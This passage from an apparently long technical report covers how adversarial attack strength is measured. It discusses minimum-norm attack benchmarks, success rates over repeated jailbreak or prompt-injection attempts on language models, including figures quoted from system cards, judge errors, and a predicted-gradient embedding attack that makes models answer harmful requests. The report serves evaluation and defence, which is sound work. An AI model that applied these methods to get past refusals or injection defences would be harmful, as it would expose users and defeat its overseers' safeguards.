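Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that such crossings change whole rankings. When they varied the L2 budget for 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 moved by at least five places. They also compared their own sets of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, on 13 models that they had not used to choose the sets. Under the L∞ norm, their largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on ten models by the area under the curve, but on only five at the usual single budget. The area comparison is less exact than the single-budget one because AutoAttack gives no distance per input, so they drew its curve by connecting results at ten budgets with straight lines.

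An evaluator who has to choose one budget should at least choose one at which the attacks' success rates differ. *BlackboxBench* (2023) reports a black-box attack whose success rate rises from 27% at 1/255 to 100% at 32/255. At the larger budget, no other attack could score higher, even if it needed much smaller perturbations. Brendel and colleagues set the budget separately for each model so that the best attack left roughly 50% accuracy. This leaves room for success rates to differ, but it makes the budget depend on which attacks are compared.

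### How AttackBench turns a curve into a score

*Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) argued that comparing attacks at single points was unreliable, and that curves could replace those comparisons only if accompanied by a number, which *AttackBench* provides.

Each attack gets at most 2,000 queries per image, with forward and backward passes counted separately. Software wrapped around the model counts the queries. After the last one, it returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish running but gets no more information about the model. The software also keeps the smallest successful perturbation found during the run, since some attacks return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better. A fixed-budget attack has to divide the 2,000 queries among ten search steps.

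The next step builds an imaginary best attack, *a*\*, out of all the attacks tested. For each input, its distance is the smallest that any of them found:

$$d_{a^*}(x)=\min_{a} d_a(x)$$

In the example this is the last column of the first table. No single attack achieved it, because A was best on the first three images and B on the other two. Cinà and colleagues then set ε₀ to the smallest budget at which *a*\* brings robust accuracy down to zero, here 8/255, and measure the area under each attack's curve up to that point:

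$$\mathrm{AUSEC}_a(\varepsilon_0)=\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A smaller area means a stronger attack. Areas from different models are not comparable, because the models differ in clean accuracy and in ε₀. The local optimality of attack *a* on model θ corrects for this:

$$\xi_\theta^a=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\mathrm{AUSEC}_a(\varepsilon_0)}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\mathrm{AUSEC}_{a^*}(\varepsilon_0)}$$

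The product $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area that an attack would leave if it never succeeded within ε₀. The numerator is how much of that area the attack removes, and the denominator is how much *a*\* removes. An attack that matches *a*\* scores 1 and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. Global optimality is the plain average of these scores over the *M* models tested:

$$\xi^a=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\theta}\xi_\theta^a$$

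For the five images, the full area is 8 and *a*\* leaves an area of 4. A leaves 4.4, C leaves 5.0 and B leaves 5.4, so their local optimality scores are 90%, 75% and 65%. B comes last, although it is the only attack that fools the model on all five images within 8/255. A's distances of 12 and 16 count the same as C's two failures because all four lie beyond ε₀, and small distances on the easy images raise the score. For an attacker who has a budget of 8/255 and must fool many inputs, B should rank first.

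### What the benchmark found

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 models with the full test set, and a selection on four ImageNet models with 5,000 images. They tested only untargeted versions and used default settings wherever the query limit allowed.

For the L0 norm, σ-zero had the highest global optimality, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. DDN led for L2 on both datasets, although APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, matched its 92.9% on CIFAR-10. For L1, PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2%, and APGD was slightly ahead of it on ImageNet, 98% to 97.3%. For L∞, the leader on both datasets was a variant of APGD that targets several classes in turn and keeps the closest result. No attack reached 100%, so even the leaders missed smaller perturbations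 that some other attack found. APGD's results also show that a fixed-budget attack can compete on minimum distance when combined with a search over budgets.

At the other end of the ranking, FGSM for the L∞ norm fooled the CIFAR-10 models on 97.6% of images with no limit on perturbation size, but its global optimality was 62.9% because it used much larger perturbations than necessary.

The gaps between implementations of the same attack were often wider than the gaps between good attacks. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, APGD's original code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced this to the number of random starts, which was one in the original and five in ART. The extra starts used up the queries at large perturbation budgets, so the search stopped before it tried small ones. On ImageNet with the L2 norm, the original code scored only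 36.2%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9%. These two versions used different loss functions. All these results are for default settings with a limit of 2,000 queries. With more queries, the ART version might recover much of the difference.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) use the same results to warn anyone who certifies models that a certificate based on a poorly implemented attack means little. They recommend checking an attack's code before relying on it, and they update a public leaderboard as people submit new attacks.

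### Testing the score

The reference in this kind of leaderboard can change, because *a*\* contains only the attacks that someone has entered. Scionis and colleagues state that the score is relative to the pool. A new entry can lower every existing attack's score, which is harmless on its own, but it can also change the order of those attacks.

Suppose two models both have 100% clean accuracy and an ε₀ of 20/255. Attack A finds the smallest perturbation for every input on model 1, and attack B does so on model 2. The areas are in units of 1/255.

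| | Area left by A | Area left by B | Area left by *a*\* | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Model 2, before the new entry | 14 | 12 | 12 | 75% | 100% |
| Model 2, after the new entry | 14 | 12 | 4 | 37.5% | 50% |

A's global optimality is 87.5% and B's is 90%, so B leads. Then someone submits a new attack that is no better than A on any input of model 1 but far better than both on model 2, where it leaves an area of 4. One very hard input keeps ε₀ at 20/255. A now scores 68.75% and B 65%, so A leads, although neither attack has changed.

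The new entry causes the reversal by changing the denominator. It raises the area removed by *a*\* on model 2 from 8 to 16, so each unit of area that A or B removes there adds half as much to its score. B's advantage on model 2 shrinks from 25 points to 12.5, while A's advantage on model 1 stays at 20 points.

On a single model, the order of two old attacks can't change as long as ε₀ stays the same, because both scores have the same denominator. But ε₀ is the smallest distance found for the hardest input, so a new result on one image can change it. An unusually hard image also brings all scores closer together. If that image needs 100/255 and every other image needs 2/255, an attack that uses 4/255 on the others, twice the necessary distance, still scores 98%.

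The benchmark is still useful. A difference as large as 90.9% against 26% would hold under almost any change to the pool, though the order of two attacks at 98% and 97.3% might not. An evaluator who cites a score should give its date and the list of attacks behind it. Reporting the distances themselves is better still, because comparing two attacks input by input doesn't depend on which other attacks are in the pool. Scionis and colleagues face the same problem with a similar score for defences, and they address it by fixing and publishing the reference pool.

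### Distance to many target classes

All the *AttackBench* scores are for untargeted attacks. For an attacker with a list of *K* targets, each input has *K* distances. Writing $d_{ij}$ for the smallest perturbation found that sends input *i* to target *j*, there are three natural summaries:

$$d_i^{\text{near}}=\min_j d_{ij},\qquad d_i^{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_j d_{ij},\qquad d_i^{\text{far}}=\max_j d_{ij}$$

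An input counts towards the previous section's any-target rate at budget ε if its nearest distance is at most ε, and towards the all-target rate if its farthest distance is at most ε. The pairwise rate treats every input-target pair as a separate input. Each of the three rates can be plotted as a curve against ε, and the area between the pairwise curve and 100% is the mean distance over all pairs. An input's own mean distance corresponds to none of these rates, since a mean of 8/255 could come from two targets both at 8/255, or from one at 2/255 and one at 14/255.

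A single unreachable target class makes both the mean and the farthest distance infinite, while the nearest distance stays finite as long as the attack reaches at least one class.

The choice of target can affect perturbation size more than the choice of attack. With Brendel and colleagues' L2 attack, the median distance on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 0.72 when any wrong class would do and 1.16 for a given target class. On an undefended ImageNet network, the distances were 0.13 and 0.40. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack had a median distance of 0.14 on the same ImageNet network, compared with 0.13 for Brendel and colleagues' attack. The gap between untargeted and targeted distances may be wider on ImageNet because it has 999 wrong classes instead of nine, so one of them is more likely to lie unusually close, but the two networks also differ in training.

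An untargeted attack doesn't always find the nearest class. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) shows a picture of a ship that most attacks turned into an aeroplane, while the paper's own attack turned it into a dog with a much smaller perturbation. Scionis and colleagues add a separate targeted run for each of the model's nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

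Even a complete set of distances doesn't directly give the budget needed for a set of successes. In the traffic-sign table at the start, the nearest, mean and farthest distances averaged 5.3, 8.3 and 11.3 (in units of 1/255). Suppose the attacker must turn the three signs into three different classes. All three nearest distances are for "20 km/h", so only one of them can be used. The arrangement with the smallest budget sends the 60 sign to "stop" at 4, the 80 sign to "no entry" at 10 and the 120 sign to "20 km/h" at 8. The attacker needs a budget of 10/255, which matches none of the three averages. The budget for a whole set is the largest distance in the arrangement the attacker chooses, while an average includes pairs the attacker will never use.

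The size of a perturbation measures how visible the change is, not how much work it took to find. Two attacks can return the same perturbation after 20 queries and after 2,000, and *AttackBench* gives them the same optimality score because both stayed within the query limit. An attacker with a fixed norm budget gains nothing from shrinking a perturbation that already fits within it, so the extra queries a minimum-norm attack uses to shrink it could have gone to the next input.

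## Success after repeated attempts

An attacker whose first attempt fails can often try again. On images, an attempt may be one run of PGD, and each restart from a new random point is another. On a language model, an attempt is usually one response to one prompt. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal the first time and an answer the second. Success within *k* attempts means at least one of the *k* works. *ME-Net* (2019), a paper on a defence for image classifiers, applies this rule by counting the classifier as correct on an image only if none of the restarts fooled it.

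Suppose every attempt on input *i* succeeds with the same probability $p_i$, whatever happened on the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p_i)^k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, average this over the whole set. For *N* inputs,

$$\mathrm{ASR}@k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big]$$

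An attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt on an input therefore succeeds at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same average but defines *p* as the chance of a safe response, so a prompt's success rate after $k$ attempts is $1-p^k$.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula fails if one attempt affects the next or if several attempts tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, so 100 attempts with that prompt are no more likely to succeed than one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes an attack, FAB, that starts each new run at a distance that depends on the best perturbation so far, so earlier runs affect later ones. An attacker who learns from failures may have a better chance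 on the tenth attempt than on the first.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) models attacks that vary a prompt at random. If the attacker draws a new variation for each attempt, the chance of success within a given number of attempts depends only on the average success rate over variations. If the attacker samples several responses to one variation, a poor variation makes all of them less likely to succeed.

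When a defence is randomised, repeated attempts can succeed by chance. Suppose a classifier adds random noise to its calculations and misreads an unaltered image 2% of the time. An attack that changed nothing would have about an 87% chance of fooling it at least once in 100 attempts. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids this by keeping the noise fixed when several attacks run on the same image.

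An evaluator who doubts that the attempts are independent can skip the formula, run *k* attempts on each input in the order the attacker would make them, and count the inputs with at least one success.

### Uneven chances

Attack A has a 10% chance of succeeding per attempt on every prompt. Attack B has a 50% chance on 40% of prompts and no chance on the rest, for an average of 20%. The last row shows what B would achieve if it had a 20% chance on every prompt.

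| Attempts per prompt | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| Attack B | 20% | 30% | 39% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% on every prompt | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% | 100% |

B has a higher success rate than A for up to four attempts, but a lower one from the fifth onward. B soon succeeds on almost every prompt it can succeed on, and more attempts don't help with the others. For the same average chance of success per attempt, the success rate after *k* attempts is lower when that chance varies between prompts than when it is equal for all of them, provided *k* is above 1.

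The difference is greater still for an attacker who needs the whole set. The chance that every input falls within *k* attempts each is the product of the individual chances:

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ fall})=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big]$$

With 20 prompts and 50 attempts on each, attack A succeeds at least once on every prompt about 90% of the time. Attack B can't do this if it has no chance on even one of the prompts.

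A run of failed attempts cannot distinguish zero chance of success from a very small one. If 200 attempts on a prompt all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1.5% (a one-sided 95% limit). At that rate, another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

### What system cards report

Some developers now publish success rates for several attempt counts in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. The figures below are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for a user. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The last column applies the formula, assuming that an attempt has the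 same chance of success against every target.

| Model and test | One attempt | *k* | Reported within *k* | If chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, coding scenarios | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |

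Every reported rate is below the equal-chance figure, and the gap is wide at 100 and 200 attempts. Uneven chances are the likely reason, though dependence between attempts could also contribute. In the coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once on 13, where equal chances would have given about 27. The unevenness is clearer in Anthropic's test of computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. In that test, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all on one of the 14 scenarios.

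The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects incoming material, the share of successful coding attempts against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The difference of three scenarios could be chance, but a reader who saw only one measure would still reach a different conclusion about whether the safeguard helped or did harm, depending on which one it was.

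The older benchmark gave results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic retired it because recent Claude models scored at or near the best possible result, so it no longer showed differences between them. Its replacement gives results after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. A VentureBeat comparison of 2026 safety documents found results for several attempt counts for Claude Opus 4.8, a single score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models.

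VentureBeat also reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where success rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th. The last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14. If this test had 14 scenarios, like the later one for Opus 5, each scenario accounted for about seven percentage points.

### How success grows with more attempts

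Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain an apparent contradiction. They used data from an earlier study that had attacked several language models repeatedly on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with *k*, as the formula predicts. For most models, however, the average over requests followed a much slower power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}@k)\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

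with constants *a* and *b* for each model. When few requests are left, the left-hand side is roughly the share that has not yet fallen.

The explanation is again that the chance of success per attempt, *p*, varies between requests. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of failures after *k* attempts is exactly 1/(*k*+1), so reducing it to 1% takes 99 attempts. If every request had *p* = 0.5, which is the same average, seven attempts would be enough. Requests with a small *p* take longer to succeed, and enough of them close to zero will slow the average to a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the exponent *b* depends on how densely the values of *p* are concentrated near zero. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception. Every request eventually succeeded against it, so the values of *p* were not concentrated near zero, and its success rate rose faster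 than any power law.

Two papers from 2026 differ on what happens at large *k*. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* proposes a model in which growth stays a power law if some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, but eventually becomes exponential if even the safest prompts have some fixed chance of failure. *Escaping Alignment* disputes that the data follow a clean power law and argues that the later speed-up is consistent with the limited size of the prompt sets. This is plausible because any finite set has a hardest prompt. If that prompt's chance of failure is above zero, the average follows its exponential curve once attacks have succeeded on all the others. The speed-up may therefore reveal little about prompts outside the set.

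This makes extrapolation risky. From *n* independent attempts on an input, of which *c* succeeded, an evaluator can estimate success within *k* as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* include a success. One success in ten attempts gives an estimate of 50% for *k* = 5. Putting 0.1 into the earlier formula instead gives 41%, and that shortcut is too low on average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate exists only if *n* is at least *k*, so ten attempts per prompt can't give an unbiased estimate of success within 100. When *k* is larger than *n*, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the distribution of chances across prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues do this by fitting a curve to the observed success counts, and on synthetic data their method recovered the exponent far more accurately than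 a straight-line fit to the averages. But *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that one such fit, which uses a beta distribution sorted into bins, consistently underestimates the chances.

Restarts on images usually add much less. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), a single 100-step attack left a CIFAR-10 model with 57.2% accuracy. With 1,000 restarts, accuracy was still 52.9%, measured on 1,000 images. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019), accuracy levelled off after nine restarts. For most images, the attack either fools these networks on the first try or fails however often it restarts, so its chance of success on each try is near 1 or near 0.

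Restarts can still matter for close comparisons. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three restarts raised success rates without changing which type of network was more vulnerable. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tested systems that steer agents through a grid. Taking the worst of five restarts lowered results by 3 to 8 percentage points but did not change the ranking. The paper describes this correction as an order of magnitude smaller than the gap between its best system and an undefended one, but that gap was only 10 points at the lower of two budgets.

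### Comparing rates that count different things

In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new jailbreak scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31. The older attack got one response per prompt, while the new one got 392, from which a separate scoring model picked the most promising for the judge. If each attempt on a prompt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, so the two scores aren't enough to tell which attack is better.

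Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment with 49 responses at each of the new attack's 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 for most settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random, because the single-response success rate fell on many prompts but rose slightly above zero on others. They also sampled 50 responses to each unaltered prompt and reached a success rate of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the best of 17 jailbreaks in another study. The two rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different judges, but a new attack should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

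Results can sometimes be compared even when the numbers of attempts differ. Success within *k* attempts can't fall as *k* grows, so an attack that wins with fewer attempts would also win with equal ones. In *PDPGD* (2021), the paper's own attack with ten restarts beat FAB with 100 on two image datasets. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded more often within one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol than within 15 against Opus 5.

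Evaluators also disagree about whether to pick the best attempt before or after averaging. If five attacks each fool a different fifth of the inputs, the best single attack scores 20%, while the rate within five attempts is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found the label "Top-1" on both kinds of figure. (The first kind is the natural one for an attacker who wants a single prompt that works on many requests.)

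A study's prompts may not measure what it claims. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "harmful" prompts about politics against the usage policy they were supposed to violate. Answering would clearly have violated the policy for one prompt, arguably for seven, and not for two. A high success rate on such prompts doesn't show that a model is unsafe. It also can't be compared with the rate for another category whose prompts may be harder.

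### When the judge is wrong

Someone or something has to decide whether a response counts as a success, and for language models this is usually another program. If the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share *TPR* of real successes and wrongly accepts a share *FPR* of failures, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

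Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, both with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, and they differ only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. Two judges with the same overall accuracy can mislead in the same way.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges on the same responses to one attack, 520 each from Llama 2 and Llama 3. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. With the HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 had the higher rate, 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With OpenAI's moderation tool, Llama 3 had the higher rate, 7.7% against 3.5%. A human annotator found little difference, with 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The moderation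 tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator didn't count as successes, and 32 of them were refusals. The human labels come from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. For a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

Large differences between attacks remained when the judge changed. A second attack scored at least 58 points higher than the first under all eight judges. But many studies don't state what they count. Of 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harmfulness and only five developed their own definition.

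False positives become a much bigger problem with repeated attempts. The HarmBench classifier wrongly accepted six of the 992 responses that the annotator had rejected, or 0.6%. If such errors were independent, a prompt that never truly succeeded would have about a 45% chance of at least one false success within 100 attempts. A judge's errors may cluster on certain prompts, which would make this chance grow more slowly with the number of attempts. Missed successes matter less as attempts increase, because one correctly identified success is enough. An evaluator who reports success within 100 attempts should therefore check the successes by hand, or at least measure the judge's false-positive rate on each model and attack.

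### Choosing the number of attempts

Anyone who reports success at a single *k* can choose the value that makes their attack look strongest. B's designer would report success after one attempt, A's would report it after ten, and both figures would be correct. A developer who wanted a model to look safe would also prefer *k* = 1. It is best to report the whole curve, from one attempt up to the largest number tested, along with the number of successes on each input. Readers can then find where two curves cross and calculate the chance that an attack succeeds on every input in a set.

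Reporting a single *k* is reasonable when the setting fixes it. If a system locks an account after three failures, the relevant measure is success within three attempts. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't make many attempts without raising the risk of detection, so a rate after 200 attempts may overstate the danger to a closely monitored system and understate the danger to an unmonitored one. The curve also assumes that every input gets its own *k* attempts, whereas an attacker with a shared total could stop attacking each input after the first success and use the remaining attempts on others.

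## Time, queries and throughput

Attempts are a poor unit for dividing limited effort, because one attempt with ten-step PGD takes about ten times as long as one with FGSM. Evaluators can use finer units, but each one misses some of the work.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | One turn of the attack's main loop | How many passes through the model each turn takes |
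| Forward or backward pass | One run through the model in either direction | Cost differences between passes, and work outside the model |
| Black-box query | One call to the target model | Computing on the attacker's own machines, and the risk of raising an alarm |
| Attempt | One complete run of the attack, or one sampled response | How long the run takes |
| Second | Time on one particular machine | The price of the machine, and work before the clock starts or after it stops |

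Iteration counts are the hardest to compare. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks need two passes per iteration, while others add restarts or search for good settings inside the loop. In 100 iterations, one attack may use 200 passes and another 2,000. Counting passes solves this problem, and *AttackBench* sets its query limit this way. But this method counts forward and backward passes equally, even though a backward pass usually takes longer.

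Studies of black-box attacks usually count calls to the target model. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of 164 such attacks, that calls may be scarce because of fees, rate limits or fear of detection, or free if the attacker has an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware. Some attacks build their examples on a substitute model and hardly call the target. Researchers tend to allow each of these attacks the same number of iterations, but Suya and colleagues object that a real attacker wants the most success within a given time. When they allowed equal time instead, some attacks ran for more iterations and reached higher success rates.

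*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that queries the system flags as bad are worse for the attacker than other queries, because they can lead to throttling or a suspended account. The paper's attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but some needed far more queries in total. Those attacks look worse than older ones when measured by total queries, even though they may last longer against a system that suspends accounts.

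Average query counts can mislead in the same way as average distances. *Square Attack* (2019) reports the mean and median number of queries and the failure rate. One competing attack had a median close to Square Attack's, but its mean was two to seven times higher and it failed more often.

A time in seconds covers everything the attack does during the measurement, but it depends on the hardware and on how many inputs are processed together. A graphics card that perturbs a batch of 100 images in half a second has a throughput of 200 images a second, but each image is ready only after half a second. Throughput matters for bulk work, while the delay matters for an attack on live video. Times from different studies are rarely comparable. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, produced 1,000 FGSM examples from small pictures of handwritten digits in 0.3 seconds, or about 3,300 a second.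 Ciosek and colleagues produced 5.1 a second with the same method on a language model with four billion parameters.

### Two kinds of throughput

Suppose an attack processes *n* inputs in *T* seconds and succeeds on *s* of them. Its perturbation throughput is *n*/*T*, which counts every perturbed input, and its success throughput is *s*/*T*. The second is the first multiplied by the ASR:

$$\frac{s}{T}=\frac{s}{n}\times\frac{n}{T}$$

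The equation holds only if all three figures cover the same inputs and the same period. The figures must also be calculated from totals, because averaging the rates for each input gives a different answer. If an attack succeeds on an easy input in one second and then spends nine seconds failing on a hard one, its success throughput is 0.1 a second, but the average of the two inputs' rates, 1 and 0, is 0.5.

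An attack that perturbs 100 inputs a second with a 1% ASR has the same success throughput as one that perturbs two a second with a 50% ASR. The first attack fails 99 times for every success and the second fails once, so they are equally good only if failures don't matter.

### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek and colleagues made success throughput their main criterion and designed an attack on language models to raise it. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack adds a small perturbation to the embeddings of a harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection. For each model, they left out any requests it answered without an attack, which removed 26 of the 320 test prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 40 for Llama-2-7B.

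Ordinary FGSM runs the model forwards and then backwards to get the gradient. The new version runs it forwards only as far as a middle layer, takes the hidden state *h* (the numbers that this layer works with) and estimates the gradient from it:

$$\hat g = A h + b,\qquad x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$$

Here the attacker adds the step, because the gradient is of the score for the output the attacker wants. To find *A* and *b*, Ciosek and colleagues ran full forward and backward passes on a set of training prompts and recorded the hidden state and gradient at every token. They then took several FGSM steps from each prompt and recorded the pairs again, so that the training data included perturbed inputs. Finally, they fitted a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

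Their reason for expecting a linear formula to work comes from the theory of extremely wide networks. Under certain assumptions, the hidden state *H* and the gradient *G* of such a network have a joint Gaussian distribution, and the best estimate of one from the other is then linear plus a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid H]=\mu_G+\Sigma_{GH}\Sigma_{HH}^{-1}(H-\mu_H)$$

where μ stands for a mean and Σ for a covariance. Real language models don't meet these assumptions. For them, the proof shows only that no other linear formula has a smaller average squared error, and a non-linear one might be better.

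The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, the newest of the three models tested. "Exact" attacks compute the gradient and "predicted" ones estimate it. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Attack | ASR | Perturbations per second | Successes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, predicted | 6.8% (4.2–9.7) | 60.5 | 4.11 |
| FGSM with random start, predicted | 8.1% (5.2–11.3) | 60.3 | 4.88 |
| FGSM, exact | 12.6% (9.0–16.5) | 5.1 | 0.65 |
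| PGD, 2 steps, exact | 16.5% (12.3–20.7) | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| PGD, 5 steps, exact | 32.4% (27.2–37.9) | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| PGD, 10 steps, exact | 35.6% (30.4–41.1) | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| PGD, 10 steps, predicted | 3.9% (2.0–6.2) | 6.3 | 0.25 |

Prediction made FGSM about 12 times as fast and roughly halved its ASR, so success throughput rose from 0.65 to 4.11 per second, the 532% increase in the paper's abstract. The intervals for these figures, 0.47 to 0.85 and 2.54 to 5.88, are far apart. They come from resampling prompts, and almost all of their width is due to uncertainty about the ASR, because the measured speeds hardly varied. They don't account for how the comparison might change on another machine.

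The size of the gain also depends on the unit. Exact FGSM takes two passes and the predicted version takes part of one, so the gain would be only twofold if counted in whole passes. The gain in running time is much larger, because the predicted version skips the slow backward pass and stops the forward pass early.

Ciosek and colleagues plot ASR against success throughput to show the trade-off. The useful attacks lie on the Pareto frontier, where no other attack beats them on one measure without doing worse on the other. On Qwen3-4B, the frontier runs from predicted FGSM with a random start, through exact FGSM, to exact PGD with two, five and ten steps. Plain predicted FGSM does slightly worse than the random-start version on both measures, though the difference could easily be chance.

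Extra steps don't always help when the gradient is predicted. Going from one step to ten raised ASR from 12.6% to 35.6% with exact gradients, but lowered it from 6.8% to 3.9% with predicted ones. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the prediction errors build up from step to step. On Qwen2.5-3B, ten predicted steps achieved a higher ASR than one (18.7% against 11.6%), but ten exact steps reached 72.1%.

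The gain also varies between attacks. On Llama-2-7B, prediction raised FGSM's success throughput from 1.37 to 7.28 per second and lowered its ASR only from 18.6% to 15.4%. For FGM, an L2-norm version of FGSM, success throughput on the same model rose only from 0.74 to 1.01 per second, and ASR fell from 10.0% to 2.1%.

### The time it takes to check

The times measured in these experiments include only generating the perturbation. They exclude the time the model then took to write a response and the time another model took to judge whether that response was harmful. Both steps are needed to find out which perturbations worked. With predicted FGSM, an attacker has to check about 15 prompts for each success, compared with eight for exact FGSM and three for ten-step PGD.

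If an attack takes *t* seconds per prompt and checking takes *c*, the number of confirmed successes per second is ASR/(*t* + *c*). Applied to Qwen3-4B, this gives:

| Checking time per prompt | FGSM, predicted | FGSM, exact | PGD, 10 steps, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 1 second | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Exact FGSM overtakes the predicted version once checking takes more than about 0.2 seconds per prompt. At one second, the three attacks rank in the same order as they do by ASR. A large operation could check many responses at once and bring the time per prompt well below a second. The predicted attack could then keep its lead, but by much less than a factor of six.

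Developers who use an attack for adversarial training don't need to check whether each perturbed example fooled the model, because they train on it either way. Nearly all the time they spend on the attack therefore goes to producing examples.

Throughput also depends on when timing starts. Ciosek and colleagues report two tests of predicted FGM on Qwen2.5-3B with the same benchmark, both with an ASR of 22.0%. The success throughput was 14.21 per second in one test and 16.30 in the other, which excluded a warm-up step from the timing. The warm-up may explain part of the difference, and it would affect a short test more than a long one.

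### Paying for the training

A predicted attack saves time on each prompt, but someone has to train the predictor first. If training takes $T_{\text{train}}$ seconds, the attacker recovers the cost after

$$N=\frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{exact}}-t_{\text{predicted}}}$$

examples. Ciosek and colleagues timed this for FGM on Qwen2.5-3B. Training took between 159 and 260 seconds, depending on the training prompts, and the break-even point was between 1,280 and 2,113 examples. That is at least four times the 320 prompts in the HarmBench test set. They didn't cost the training for the headline result on Qwen3-4B, but prediction saves about 0.18 seconds per prompt there, which is less than a minute over the whole test set.

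Amortised success throughput spreads the training time over all the attacked examples. In the timed case, which used HarmBench prompts for both training and testing, predicted FGM had an ASR of 12.6% and exact FGM 6.1%. The figures below for predicted FGM include 260 seconds of training.

| Examples attacked | Successes per second, predicted | Successes per second, exact |
|---|---|---|
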